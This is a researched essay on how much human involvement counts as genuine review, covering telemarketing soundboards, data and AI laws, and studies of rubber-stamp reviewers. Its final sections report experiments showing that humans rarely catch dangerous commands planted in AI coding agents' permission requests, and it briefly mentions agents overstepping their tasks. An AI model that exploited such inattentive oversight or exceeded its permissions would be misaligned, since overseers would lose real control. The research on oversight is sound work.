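Call Assistant, a telemarketing company, asked FTC staff about its soundboard system before the consent provision took effect. Judges Wilkins and Millett (2018) later disagreed in *Soundboard Association v. Federal Trade Commission* about the legal weight of the staff's advice, but the facts of the exchange are mostly clear. Call Assistant said its agents could interrupt a recording at any time and that they "hear every word spoken by the call recipient".

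Lois Greisman, an associate director at the FTC, replied on September 11, 2009 that the rule did not prohibit these calls. She wrote that an ordinary robocall has no live agent who "controls the content and continuity of what is said". She added that her advice did not bind the Commission and held only if the company's practices matched its description.

Accounts differ on whether Call Assistant told the staff how many calls each agent would handle at once. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (2019) says the company described agents handling one call at a time. Wilkins wrote only that the company never mentioned simultaneous calls, which he called a misrepresentation "by omission". On either account, the staff approved soundboards without knowing that one operator might be holding several conversations.

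### Why staff changed their minds

Greisman withdrew the advice on November 10, 2016, effective the following May. By then the staff had evidence that companies routinely had one operator run several calls at once. Representatives of a telemarketing trade group had acknowledged the practice at a meeting in February 2016, and Call Assistant had publicly described it as an advantage of its technology. Greisman had treated the clips as a substitute for the agent's own voice, but an agent speaking live can't hold several separate conversations at the same time.

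Consumers had also complained that the clips did not answer their questions, that no live person came on when they asked for one, and that some calls ended when they asked a question. Meanwhile, companies were citing the 2009 letter to defend themselves against consumers' lawsuits.

Greisman's remaining reason was the wording of the rule. A soundboard plays recorded audio, so a soundboard call "delivers a prerecorded message". The rule had the same wording in 2009, when she gave more weight to its purpose. If her later reading is right, the wording alone is enough for her conclusion, and the complaints and the number of calls per operator explain only why the staff looked again.

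For the same reason, the staff would not accept limiting each operator to one call at a time. A clip is still a recording when the operator is listening to only one person, and the lawyer Hutnik (2017), in *Judge Upholds FTC Staff Opinion that Avatar Calls are Prerecorded Messages*, reports that such a limit would not have changed the staff's analysis. The limit might not have kept many soundboards in use anyway. A trade group representative had told the staff that no call center would use the technology under that limit, because the equipment paid for itself only if agents could handle more calls.

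The staff's reading of this provision awkwardly requires written consent when an attentive operator chooses clips for one person, but not when a bored worker reads a script aloud. However, the reading spares the FTC from having to find out how many conversations an operator was holding at once, which the person called cannot know.

### What an operator can give each call

The number of cases per person matters wherever a rule relies on human attention. An operator handling three calls at once can give each an average of 20 seconds of attention per minute, compared with 60 seconds for a single call.

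Twenty seconds could be enough, because the operator is free while a clip plays. Suppose that in every 15 seconds of conversation, the person called speaks for four seconds, the operator takes one second to choose a clip, and the clip plays for ten. The operator is then busy listening or choosing for a third of each call. Three calls would exactly fill the operator's time if the people called took perfect turns speaking.

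People on simultaneous calls don't know about each other, so they won't coordinate when they need the operator. If an operator handles three calls, and each needs the operator a third of the time, independently of the others, then when one person needs the operator, the chance that neither of the other two does is (2/3)², or 44%. The chance that at least one of them does is therefore 56%. With *k* calls, this chance is 1 − (2/3)^(*k*−1). The table also gives the labor cost of a one-minute conversation at an assumed wage of $15 an hour.

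| Calls per operator | Attention per call, each minute | Chance that another call needs the operator at the same moment | Labor cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 seconds | 0% | 25 cents |
| 2 | 30 seconds | 33% | 12.5 cents |
| 3 | 20 seconds | 56% | 8.3 cents |
| 5 | 12 seconds | 80% | 5 cents |
| 10 | 6 seconds | 97% | 2.5 cents |

The percentages depend on the assumption that each call needs the operator a third of the time, and longer clips would lower them. Conversations would also run longer if people had to wait for replies, which would reduce the savings. Still, the model shows how the staffing might have led to the complaints. When two people need attention at once, the operator must guess at a reply or leave one of them in silence. Speaking aloud makes this worse, because during 30 seconds of live conversation with one person, nobody is listening to the others.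 An operator with several calls so has a reason not to speak, even when someone asks for a live person.

Moving an operator from one call at a time to three cuts the labor cost per call by two thirds. A company can do this while still letting the operator hear people, choose replies and interrupt recordings, so every row of the table would satisfy a rule that only requires a live agent on the call. Another minute per call would have changed little for a clicker agent, who had almost nothing to decide. A soundboard operator had real decisions to make, but too little time for them if the company assigned too many calls.

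### The industry's case

The Soundboard Association's *Final Brief for Appellant* (2017) describes soundboard technology as a "proxy voice" for a live agent. The trade association, which represented companies that made or used soundboards, compared choosing clips to reading from a menu of written scripts. It said soundboards helped agents with certain disabilities and agents whose accents customers might otherwise struggle to understand. It also said recordings ensured that customers heard legally required disclosures accurately and in full.

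These benefits are real, but none of them requires an operator to handle more than one call at a time. Yet the trade group said that call centers would abandon soundboards under a one-call limit. For most employers, the savings on labor seem to have mattered more than the help for particular workers.

The association also argued that the FTC should punish companies that misused soundboards instead of restricting all soundboard use. In its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2018), it pointed out that the software recorded delays in fractions of a second, so investigators could use the existing rule on abandoned calls against operators who kept people waiting. This might have worked for silences, but not for prompt replies that had nothing to do with the question.

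The industry's complaint about reliance was stronger, because companies had built their businesses over seven years on advice from the officials who enforced the rule. PACE (2019), a call center trade association, said the reversal left companies to choose between laying off employees and risking penalties of $40,000 per call.

### *Soundboard Association v. FTC*

The association sued in January 2017. It argued that the FTC should have sought public comment before changing its position, and that the consent rule violated free speech by treating charities' appeals to new donors differently from appeals to previous donors.

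Mehta ruled for the FTC in April. He thought the 2016 letter was final enough for a court to review but only interpreted an existing rule, so the FTC did not have to invite comments. On free speech, he held that the rule distinguished between people by their relationship with the charity, not by what the caller said. The association had not asked him to decide whether the staff's interpretation was unreasonable, and he did not.

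A year later, the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to set aside his judgment and dismiss the case. Wilkins wrote for the majority that the letter was not a final decision of the FTC, because it came from staff and the Commission remained free to disagree. He was unsympathetic to companies that said they had relied on the 2009 letter. It had approved only the practices that Call Assistant described, so companies whose operators ran several calls had never had the staff's approval. He also blamed the industry for not correcting the staff's mistake, since a correction might have prompted them to reconsider sooner.

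Millett dissented because the letter had immediate consequences for companies, which had to stop using soundboards for sales calls or risk penalties. She thought it unrealistic to expect a second opinion from the Commission, since staff had written 57 of the 59 advisory opinions on its website. Her objection is strongest for a company whose operators each handled one call at a time, because it would have done what the 2009 letter described and still lost that letter's protection. Wilkins's answer is much stronger against companies whose operators handled several calls at once.

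The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2019, as Mauro and Coyle (2019) reported in *Justices Won't Be Sounding Board on 'Final Agency Action'*. That month, the National Law Review's *Call Center Challenges FTC Opinion Letter on Soundboard* (2019) described another lawsuit over the FTC's letter, brought by Unified Data Services. The company's operators sometimes ran several calls at once.

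The association's lawsuit therefore produced no appellate ruling on whether a soundboard call delivers a prerecorded message. After the appeal, the FTC (2018) told marketers that, in its staff's unchanged view, soundboard calls required each consumer's written consent. The 2016 letter did not restrict soundboards in political calls, surveys, purely informational calls or calls that customers made themselves. The staff said these calls made up a "significant percentage" of soundboard use.

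### Yodel's 1.4 billion calls

The largest numbers come from the government's case against Yodel Technologies, a Florida telemarketer, which the FTC publicized in July 2023. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* alleged that Yodel made over 1.4 billion calls between January 2018 and May 2021, about 1.1 million a day, and used soundboards in all or a substantial number of them. More than 500 million of the calls went to numbers on the Do Not Call Registry. Calling those numbers can be unlawful whether a person or a recording is speaking.

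According to the complaint, Yodel's operators played clips such as "Can you hear me okay?" to keep people on the line until the operators could transfer them to a client's live salesperson. The people called might therefore speak to a human, but only after hearing recordings.

At this scale, having each operator handle several calls at once saves a lot of money. If people answered 20% of 1.1 million daily calls and each conversation lasted a minute, Yodel would have needed about 460 operators on eight-hour shifts if each handled one call at a time, but only about 150 if each handled three. At $15 an hour, that would save about $37,000 a day in wages. Yodel's actual staffing may have been quite different.

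Consumers filed more than 100,000 complaints about numbers associated with Yodel, or about one for every 14,000 calls. A regulator that waits for complaints will therefore learn of only a very small share of the calls.

Yodel had apparent consent for many of its calls. It bought contact details from websites that offered things like job listings and insurance quotes. On one of them, Quick-Jobs.com, a job seeker who clicked a large "continue" button supposedly agreed to robocalls from dozens of "partners", whose names appeared only behind a link in small print. Yodel made more than 13 million calls to people who had used that site. The government alleged that these clicks were not the written agreement with a specific seller that the rule required.

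### Recorded voices under the TCPA

The TCPA separately restricts artificial and prerecorded voices, which also raised the question of whether soundboard calls count as prerecorded. The National Law Review reported that a soundboard company had asked the FCC to rule that a call is prerecorded only if all of it is. Earlier FCC statements gave the company some support, but several trial courts had suggested that any recorded voice was enough.

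Yodel also asked the FCC for an exemption, for more than 77 million calls, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Robot Calls (prerecorded audio clips) Are Prerecorded Calls. And the FCC Agrees*. The Center argued that the TCPA restricts calls that use a prerecorded *voice*, not only those that deliver a prerecorded message. It also cited a Senate report from the time of the TCPA, which said that a live caller could play a recording after getting the person's express consent. That would give the human caller a real job, asking first and accepting the answer. As the article's title indicates, the Center understood the FCC to agree that clips make a call prerecorded.

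### AI voices

A soundboard needs an operator to choose the clips, while software that generates speech can compose and speak a reply without one. On February 8, 2024, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the TCPA, so calls that use them generally need the same consent as calls with recorded voices. The agency later proposed that AI-generated calls also disclose the technology at the start of each call, as the National Consumer Law Center (2024) noted in comments on the proposal.

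A company might have a person monitor AI calls and take over when something goes wrong. In Baum and Laux's terms, a soundboard operator is in the loop for each reply, because nothing plays until the operator chooses it. The supervisor of an AI caller would be on the loop, because the conversation continues unless the supervisor steps in. Without the need to wait for a person, there is no longer the same practical limit on the number of calls per person. A soundboard operator with 50 calls would leave most of them silent, and the company would soon notice. An AI system could keep all 50 conversations going while its supervisor had an average of 1.2 seconds a minute for each.

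Under the FCC's 2024 ruling, the company should need consent however closely a supervisor listens, because the voice is still artificial. After *McLaughlin*, trial judges may disagree with that ruling, but a computer-generated voice is artificial in the ordinary sense. The FCC could also loosen the rules, as it was considering for political robocalls in 2026.

The FTC's wording covers AI voices less clearly. Greisman's textual argument worked because somebody had recorded the clips before the call, but a company could argue that a sentence composed during the call is not "prerecorded". That company would still face the abandoned-call rule, which requires a live sales representative within two seconds. It might claim that a supervisor listening to 50 conversations is the representative on each one.

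## How data and AI laws define human involvement

Telephone law left judges to decide how little a person could do and still count as involved. Newer laws on data and AI more often try to define what the person must understand, what power they must have and what they must do. A hard case for all of these laws is a recruiter who sees software's ranking of job applicants, may change it, and never does. Unlike a clicker agent, who had no real choice about whom to call, the recruiter has a choice. She may leave the ranking alone because she reads every application and agrees with it, or because she reads none of them.

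### "Solely" in Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, restricts "solely" automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore exempts decisions that are not solely automated, and it may require a company with no human in its process to provide one afterwards.

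Article 22 of the GDPR does not specify how much a person must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated, and on a literal reading one click might be enough. The EU's data protection authorities rejected that reading in guidelines they revised in February 2018. They wrote that a company cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement", and that an employee who routinely applies a machine's profiles without influencing the result does not count as human involvement. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Companies should also record how far humans are involved, and at what stage, when they assess a system's risks.

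The FCC never gave a comparable answer about clicker agents. The European guidelines do not bind courts, but the authorities that wrote them also enforce the GDPR and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to let companies rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

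### When the score is the decision

In its SCHUFA judgment of December 7, 2023, the EU Court of Justice considered human involvement that came after an automated calculation. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a loan to an applicant, referred to as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

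The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases when the applicant had a poor score. The EU judges also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not use the GDPR to make SCHUFA explain the score, and the bank usually would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

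A loan officer who had to approve each refusal would be a gate in Baum and Laux's terms. They accept that their causal test does not settle whether a score legally counts as a decision. The judges in the clicker cases looked for a human act at the moment of launch and found one, whereas the Court in SCHUFA looked for the step that largely settled the outcome, and no human took part in that step.

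The ruling leaves two uncertainties. A bank that refuses almost everyone with a poor score clearly "draws strongly" on the score, but it is harder to say whether a bank that refuses 70% of them does. It is also unclear how far the ruling applies when one company both produces and uses the score, because the case involved two companies. An employer that builds its own ranking software can explain its own rankings, so the Court's worry about a gap in protection is less relevant, but the employer must still show that a person took a real part in the decision.

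### "A purely symbolic act"

On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case about Uber's use of human reviewers. Uber, whose European headquarters is in Amsterdam, had closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged signs of fraud. The drivers, from Britain and Portugal, asked for an explanation of the automated decisions. Uber replied that employees on a specialist team in Kraków had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted that account in 2021.

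The appeal court, however, found that the human intervention was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The employees had worked at a distance, and the drivers had no chance to give their side before losing their accounts. The court ordered Uber to explain how it had reached the decisions.

In a case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the lower court found that software deducted money from drivers' earnings with no human involved. The appeal court went further and ordered Ola to explain how it used drivers' earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores" when allocating work.

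The Uber ruling is the closest European counterpart to *Glasser*, but the result was the opposite. The American judges accepted Hilton's clicks as human involvement because the system needed them, while the Dutch judges asked what Uber's employees had contributed and expected Uber to prove it. Who had to produce the evidence probably mattered as much as the wording of the two laws, since neither the drivers nor Glasser could see what happened inside the companies.

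### Britain and California add detail

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new provisions took effect on February 5, 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers can also make regulations on which kinds of involvement count.

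Most of the detail therefore comes from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator. Under its AI guidance, reviewers should weigh a system's recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. As Wilson and colleagues complain, AI suppliers and academic papers rarely explain how to achieve this.

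The 2025 Act also loosened the restrictions on full automation. Companies may now automate most significant decisions that do not use sensitive data, such as health records, provided they tell people about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest it. Under the old Article 22, a British employer that used a token reviewer avoided a general prohibition as well as safeguards. It now avoids only the safeguards, so the incentive for token involvement is smaller but still exists.

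California's privacy agency wrote the fullest definition of the human's part. Its rules on automated decision-making technology, which regulators approved in September 2025, cover technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making. A business escapes only if its human reviewer meets three conditions:

- they know how to interpret and use the technology's output
- they review and analyze that output together with any other relevant information
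- they have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A clicker agent who has only a name and number would fail the second condition. The rules took effect on January 1, 2026, but businesses already using the technology for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027 to comply. They must then tell people about it, explain its use on request and generally let them opt out. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified human who can overturn the decision. The agency and the state attorney general enforce the rules.

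An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitate[d]" a human decision, such as by producing a score used as a key factor. Under that draft, the ranking could have been covered even if the recruiter read every application. The agency dropped that provision in 2025 after businesses objected. Industry groups now offer California's narrower test as a model. CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, told Colorado's regulators that their state had set a much lower threshold than California's.

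### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has the longest record of how an exemption in an AI law works in practice. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 5, 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", so tools with a smaller role in the decision are exempt.

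The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection narrowed that phrase in its rules. The rules cover a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment. They do not require the human to have any training, knowledge or power to change the outcome. An employer can stay outside the law by deciding that the software's ranking counts for no more than an interview. That decision is hard to check because recruiters seldom assign numerical weights to what they consider.

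*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, tested how the law worked. For the study, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They found 18 reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit.

The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may have used no hiring software, and others may have used it but concluded that their recruiters had enough discretion to take it outside the law. An exempt employer does not have to publish anything, so its website looks the same as that of an employer that ignores the law. The researchers called this "null compliance" because they could not tell from a missing audit whether an employer had complied.

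The city did little to find out which it was. The New York State Comptroller reported in a December 2025 audit that the department had received only two complaints about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and three quarters of the calls never reached the department.

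Complaints were always likely to be rare because candidates usually learn about the software from the employer's notice, which the employer sends only if it has decided that the law applies. The candidates with the most reason to complain, those who received no notice, are therefore the least likely to know that they can. The law remains in force, with penalties of up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

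### Article 14 and the power to intervene

Whether the laws above cover a decision mostly depends on human involvement. The oversight duty in Article 14 of the EU AI Act instead applies to high-risk AI systems whether or not a human makes the final decision. The overseer must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

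These provisions detail what the overseer must know and be able to do, but they do not require the overseer to review any particular decision. In Baum and Laux's terms, the Act requires a switch, and it requires a gate only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. In those cases, two qualified people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Baum and Laux warn that one person may end up both making decisions with a system and overseeing it. For example, a recruiter who uses a hiring system and is also its overseer would be checking a process that includes her own habits.

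*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. This test would be stricter. An employer could satisfy much of Article 14 with a trained overseer who never prevents a mistake, but that overseer would do badly on this test if there were mistakes to prevent.

The Act also exempts a system on its list of high-risk uses from that label if the system does not materially influence decisions, for example because it only prepares material for a human assessment. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Software that ranks job applicants generally profiles them, so an employer can't exempt it by having a recruiter review its rankings.

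National market surveillance authorities will enforce these duties, but later than planned. The high-risk rules were due to apply on August 2, 2026, until the EU postponed them through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, published on July 24, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems on the list, which includes recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. By that month, the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, so companies still lack an official standard for what effective oversight involves.

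### Doctors who must decide

Some American states impose a stronger duty on health insurers. Since January 1, 2025, California has barred insurers' software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another health professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" must decide whether care is medically necessary after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Arizona's law, in effect since July 1, 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical necessity denial individually. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source.

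These laws require a doctor to approve denials and specify what the doctor must consider first. A doctor who signs a list of denials without opening the patients' files breaks both laws, even if the doctor had full authority to reject every denial. State insurance and health plan regulators enforce the laws, but a patient cannot tell whether the doctor named on a denial read the file. The laws generally do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical costs themselves, because federal law governs those plans.

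### What became of Colorado's AI Act

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in May 2024, but it never took effect in its original form. Legislators moved the start date from February to June 30, 2026, and xAI sued to block the law. On May 14, 2026, the governor signed a replacement that drops the original's requirements for risk management programs and impact assessments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

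Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies if a system's output "materially influence[s]" an important decision, such as one about a job, a loan or housing. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking people. Because this threshold depends on what the system contributes, human involvement does not by itself exempt a decision. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, although xAI's lawsuit could delay enforcement.

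The law also lets a person who gets a bad outcome ask for "meaningful human review" by someone who has been trained for it, has authority to override the decision, considers the available primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". Few statutes prohibit rubber-stamping so directly. But the company has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a company with thousands of rejected applicants may argue that individual reviews would cost too much.

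The rules for an older Colorado law, the Colorado Privacy Act, treat token review as a separate category called "human reviewed" processing. People can opt out of profiling for certain important decisions if the processing is "solely automated" or "human reviewed". A company may refuse the opt-out only if the processing is "human involved", which requires a person to consider the data meaningfully and have authority to change the outcome.

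Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, and he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation. In August 2026 his department, the Colorado Department of Law, published draft rules titled *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). They require the notice sent to a rejected person to describe the role of any human reviewer. In one model notice, an employee refused a promotion learns that "two human reviewers" reviewed the automated decision. She does not learn whether they opened her file or how often they disagree with the software, so the notice would read the same if they had done nothing.

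### A recruiter who never changes the list

Suppose two recruiters work from software rankings for a year and neither changes a ranking. The first reads the applications and agrees with the software each time. The second just invites whoever is at the top.

| Law | Recruiter who reads the applications | Recruiter who does not |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably outside, unless a vendor's ranking largely settles the outcome | Covered |
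| UK 2025 Act | Probably outside | Covered |
| California rules | Outside, if she can interpret the ranking | Covered |
| New York City | Depends on the weight given to the ranking | Covered |
| Colorado, 2027 | Covered if the ranking affected the outcome | Covered |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Covered, and the employer can comply | Covered, though the employer may comply on paper |

None of these laws sets a minimum number of changes, and for good reason. Baum and Laux point out that effective oversight can consist largely of watching without stepping in, because the overseer would have acted if something had gone wrong. An employer could also meet a minimum by telling recruiters to swap a few names. The two recruiters therefore differ mainly in what they read, which an outsider can't observe.

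To address this problem, Colorado's regulators proposed in an October 2026 draft that the law presume an output influenced a decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was "consistent with the outcome". The employer could rebut the presumption with evidence such as an independent review of substantial information. The presumption would apply to both recruiters, but only the first would have evidence to rebut it.

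In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this presumption confuses correlation with causation and penalizes accuracy. He has a point. If a recruiter and a program independently judge whether applicants are suitable, and each is right 90% of the time, they will agree on 82% of applicants (both right on 81%, both wrong on 1%). The presumption would apply to all of those decisions, although the software influenced none of them.

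By the same arithmetic, a record of perfect agreement is suspicious. Two independent judges who agree 82% of the time have only about a 2% chance of agreeing on 20 applicants in a row. The real chance would be higher, since a person and a program reading the same résumé tend to make the same mistakes, and some applicants are easy to judge. But a recruiter who has agreed with the software on several hundred applicants in a row has either worked with an exceptionally good program or let it decide. Her employer can find out which by checking what she opened and for how long, but a rejected applicant cannot. The presumption also places a fairly small burden on the employer when it is wrong, because a covered decision is still lawful. The employer must notify the applicant, explain the software's role, and reconsider the decision on request where that is commercially reasonable.

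## What human reviewers do in practice

In 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors reviewing claims at Cigna, an American health insurer, spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case. Cigna disputed the account, and patients sued the company. Even a single clicker agent launching all of Allied Interstate's calls would have had 2.9 seconds for each, more than twice as long.

An insurer's doctor can have the authority that data and AI laws now require and still add nothing to the decision. The doctor may have too little time or information, no real power to disagree, or no reason to. Automation bias may also lead them to follow the machine. The remedy depends on the cause, because more time won't help a reviewer who can't see the evidence.

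### Too little time

Reviews at a Los Angeles court are better documented. Debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them, often ask the court for a default judgment, a ruling in their favor because the defendant did not respond. Court staff review as many as 30,000 of these requests a year. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each one. In that time they must check more than a dozen legal requirements. The average file has about 55 pages, so an attorney who looked at every page would have about four seconds for each.

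The researchers trained law students to check 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. The students took 14.1 minutes per case on average, and three of them checked each file. They found that 4% of the cases had a defect that should have prevented judgment, such as an expired time limit or missing evidence. They also found that 10% should have led to a smaller award, and 32% contained errors that the debt buyer should have had to correct before judgment.

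The 4% is only seven or eight cases, so the researchers' estimate that Los Angeles may issue over a thousand erroneous judgments a year is rough. The students also had detailed guidelines written for the study, so the extra ten minutes may not be the only reason they found more. But no AI system was advising the attorneys, so automation bias did not cause these mistakes.

Suppose an agency's software decides 3,000 cases a day and a proper review takes 12 minutes, a little less than the students needed. Reviewing every case would take 600 hours a day, so the agency would need 100 reviewers, each spending six hours a day on files. If it hired only ten, they would have 72 seconds per case. At Cigna's reported speed, one person could finish the day's cases in an hour.

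With ten reviewers, the agency could instead give 300 cases the full 12 minutes and leave the other 2,700 to the software. If it chose the 300 at random, its reviewers would see about a tenth of the errors. It might do better by choosing the riskiest cases. But the agency can claim that a human reviewed every decision only if its reviewers look at all 3,000 cases, for 72 seconds each.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI system had graded, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for the kinds of mistakes the system was likely to make, or concentrated on borderline grades. Some also liked to focus on tests that were easy and enjoyable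 to grade, which is a poor way to find the worst errors.

Time pressure can also make a wrong recommendation more damaging. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found that participants under time pressure did not follow wrong AI advice more often, but their performance suffered more when they followed it.

### Too little information

Much of the recent evidence on reviewers concerns AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by running commands, changing files and using other services. Many agents ask the user for permission before certain actions. The user then has to judge what the action would do and whether the task needs it.

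Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about these requests and surveyed another 115. They understood agents mainly through what they could see, such as outputs, logs and changes to files. They were less sure what data an agent used or what it was doing in the background, so a person can approve a command in good faith without knowing everything it will access or change.

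Better access to the agent's work may help reviewers. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. More than half had trouble reviewing large changes, and about half found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Developers who inspected "diffs", which list what has changed in each file, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without a close look. The association was modest, and careful people may be more inclined both to inspect diffs and to check requests before approving them. Only 20% said they logged or audited what their agents did.

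Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that general-purpose AI produces fluent rationalizations that only look like explanations. A police officer who reads one may feel informed without being any better able to check the conclusion. This is an argument about policing rather than a test of what officers do, but it is a good reason not to count an explanation as evidence unless the reviewer can check it against something else.

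### Little reason to disagree

Defendants respond to only 6% of debt collection lawsuits in the Los Angeles court. An attorney who wrongly approves a request therefore seldom hears from the person harmed, while stopping a request makes more work for an overloaded court. The researchers drew about half of their sample from all requests, whatever the result, and excluded a few, including two that the court had rejected for administrative errors before review. The court eventually granted every request that remained. This does not prove that the attorneys were reluctant to object, since debt buyers may have corrected some requests before the court granted them.

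Users of AI agents have a more immediate reason to approve requests, because they want the agent to finish. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that approval requests frustrated users of Codex, the company's coding agent. Some users gave Codex full access to avoid the interruptions. Others approved commands without fully understanding them, because they lacked the expertise or were tired of reviewing.

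*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that organizations choose overseers who do not benefit from approving the output, and drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) warns that review may be only nominal if reviewers lack authority. Both papers offer arguments rather than experimental evidence. The experiments on AI agents described below can't show whether they are right, because participants were always free to refuse, but they do show that this freedom is not enough to make review effective.

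### Automation bias

Mitchell and colleagues trace the problem to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operators are to step in when it fails. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 aviation study in which people cross-checked less when they had an automated aid, and a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system showed them a wrong answer.

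To measure how often reviewers catch errors, a researcher has to know which outputs are wrong, and the simplest way to know is to plant the errors. The AI company Anthropic did this with its coding agent, Claude Code, in an experiment described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

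The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. An automated classifier that judges whether each action is safe to run blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed.

The testers also got worse as they went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Habit explains this decline better than lack of expertise does, with the testers coming to expect harmless requests and no longer reading them closely. Lack of expertise could explain a low catch rate, but it cannot easily explain a falling one, since people don't forget within an afternoon what a dangerous command looks like.

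Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was announcing a product that replaced these human approvals. The testers were also working on somebody else's project and had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Even so, real users would have to be several times more careful before most people would call their approval a reliable safeguard.

### What users of AI agents approve

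In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve without reading. But, like the recruiter who never changes a ranking, these users may have had good reason to agree. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it sees, yet it correctly refused 90.3% of the test cases in which an agent had gone too far. The planted commands are much better evidence of careless approval than the 97% approval rate.

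An independent survey of developers by Wu and colleagues supports this. It found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was nearly as high, at 61%, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. A developer may check the finished code carefully and still approve the commands an agent runs while writing it without looking at them closely.

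Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy use could have led people both to hear about more incidents and to approve more requests. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than others did. These figures are all self-reported, so the developers who admitted to carelessness may just have been more honest.

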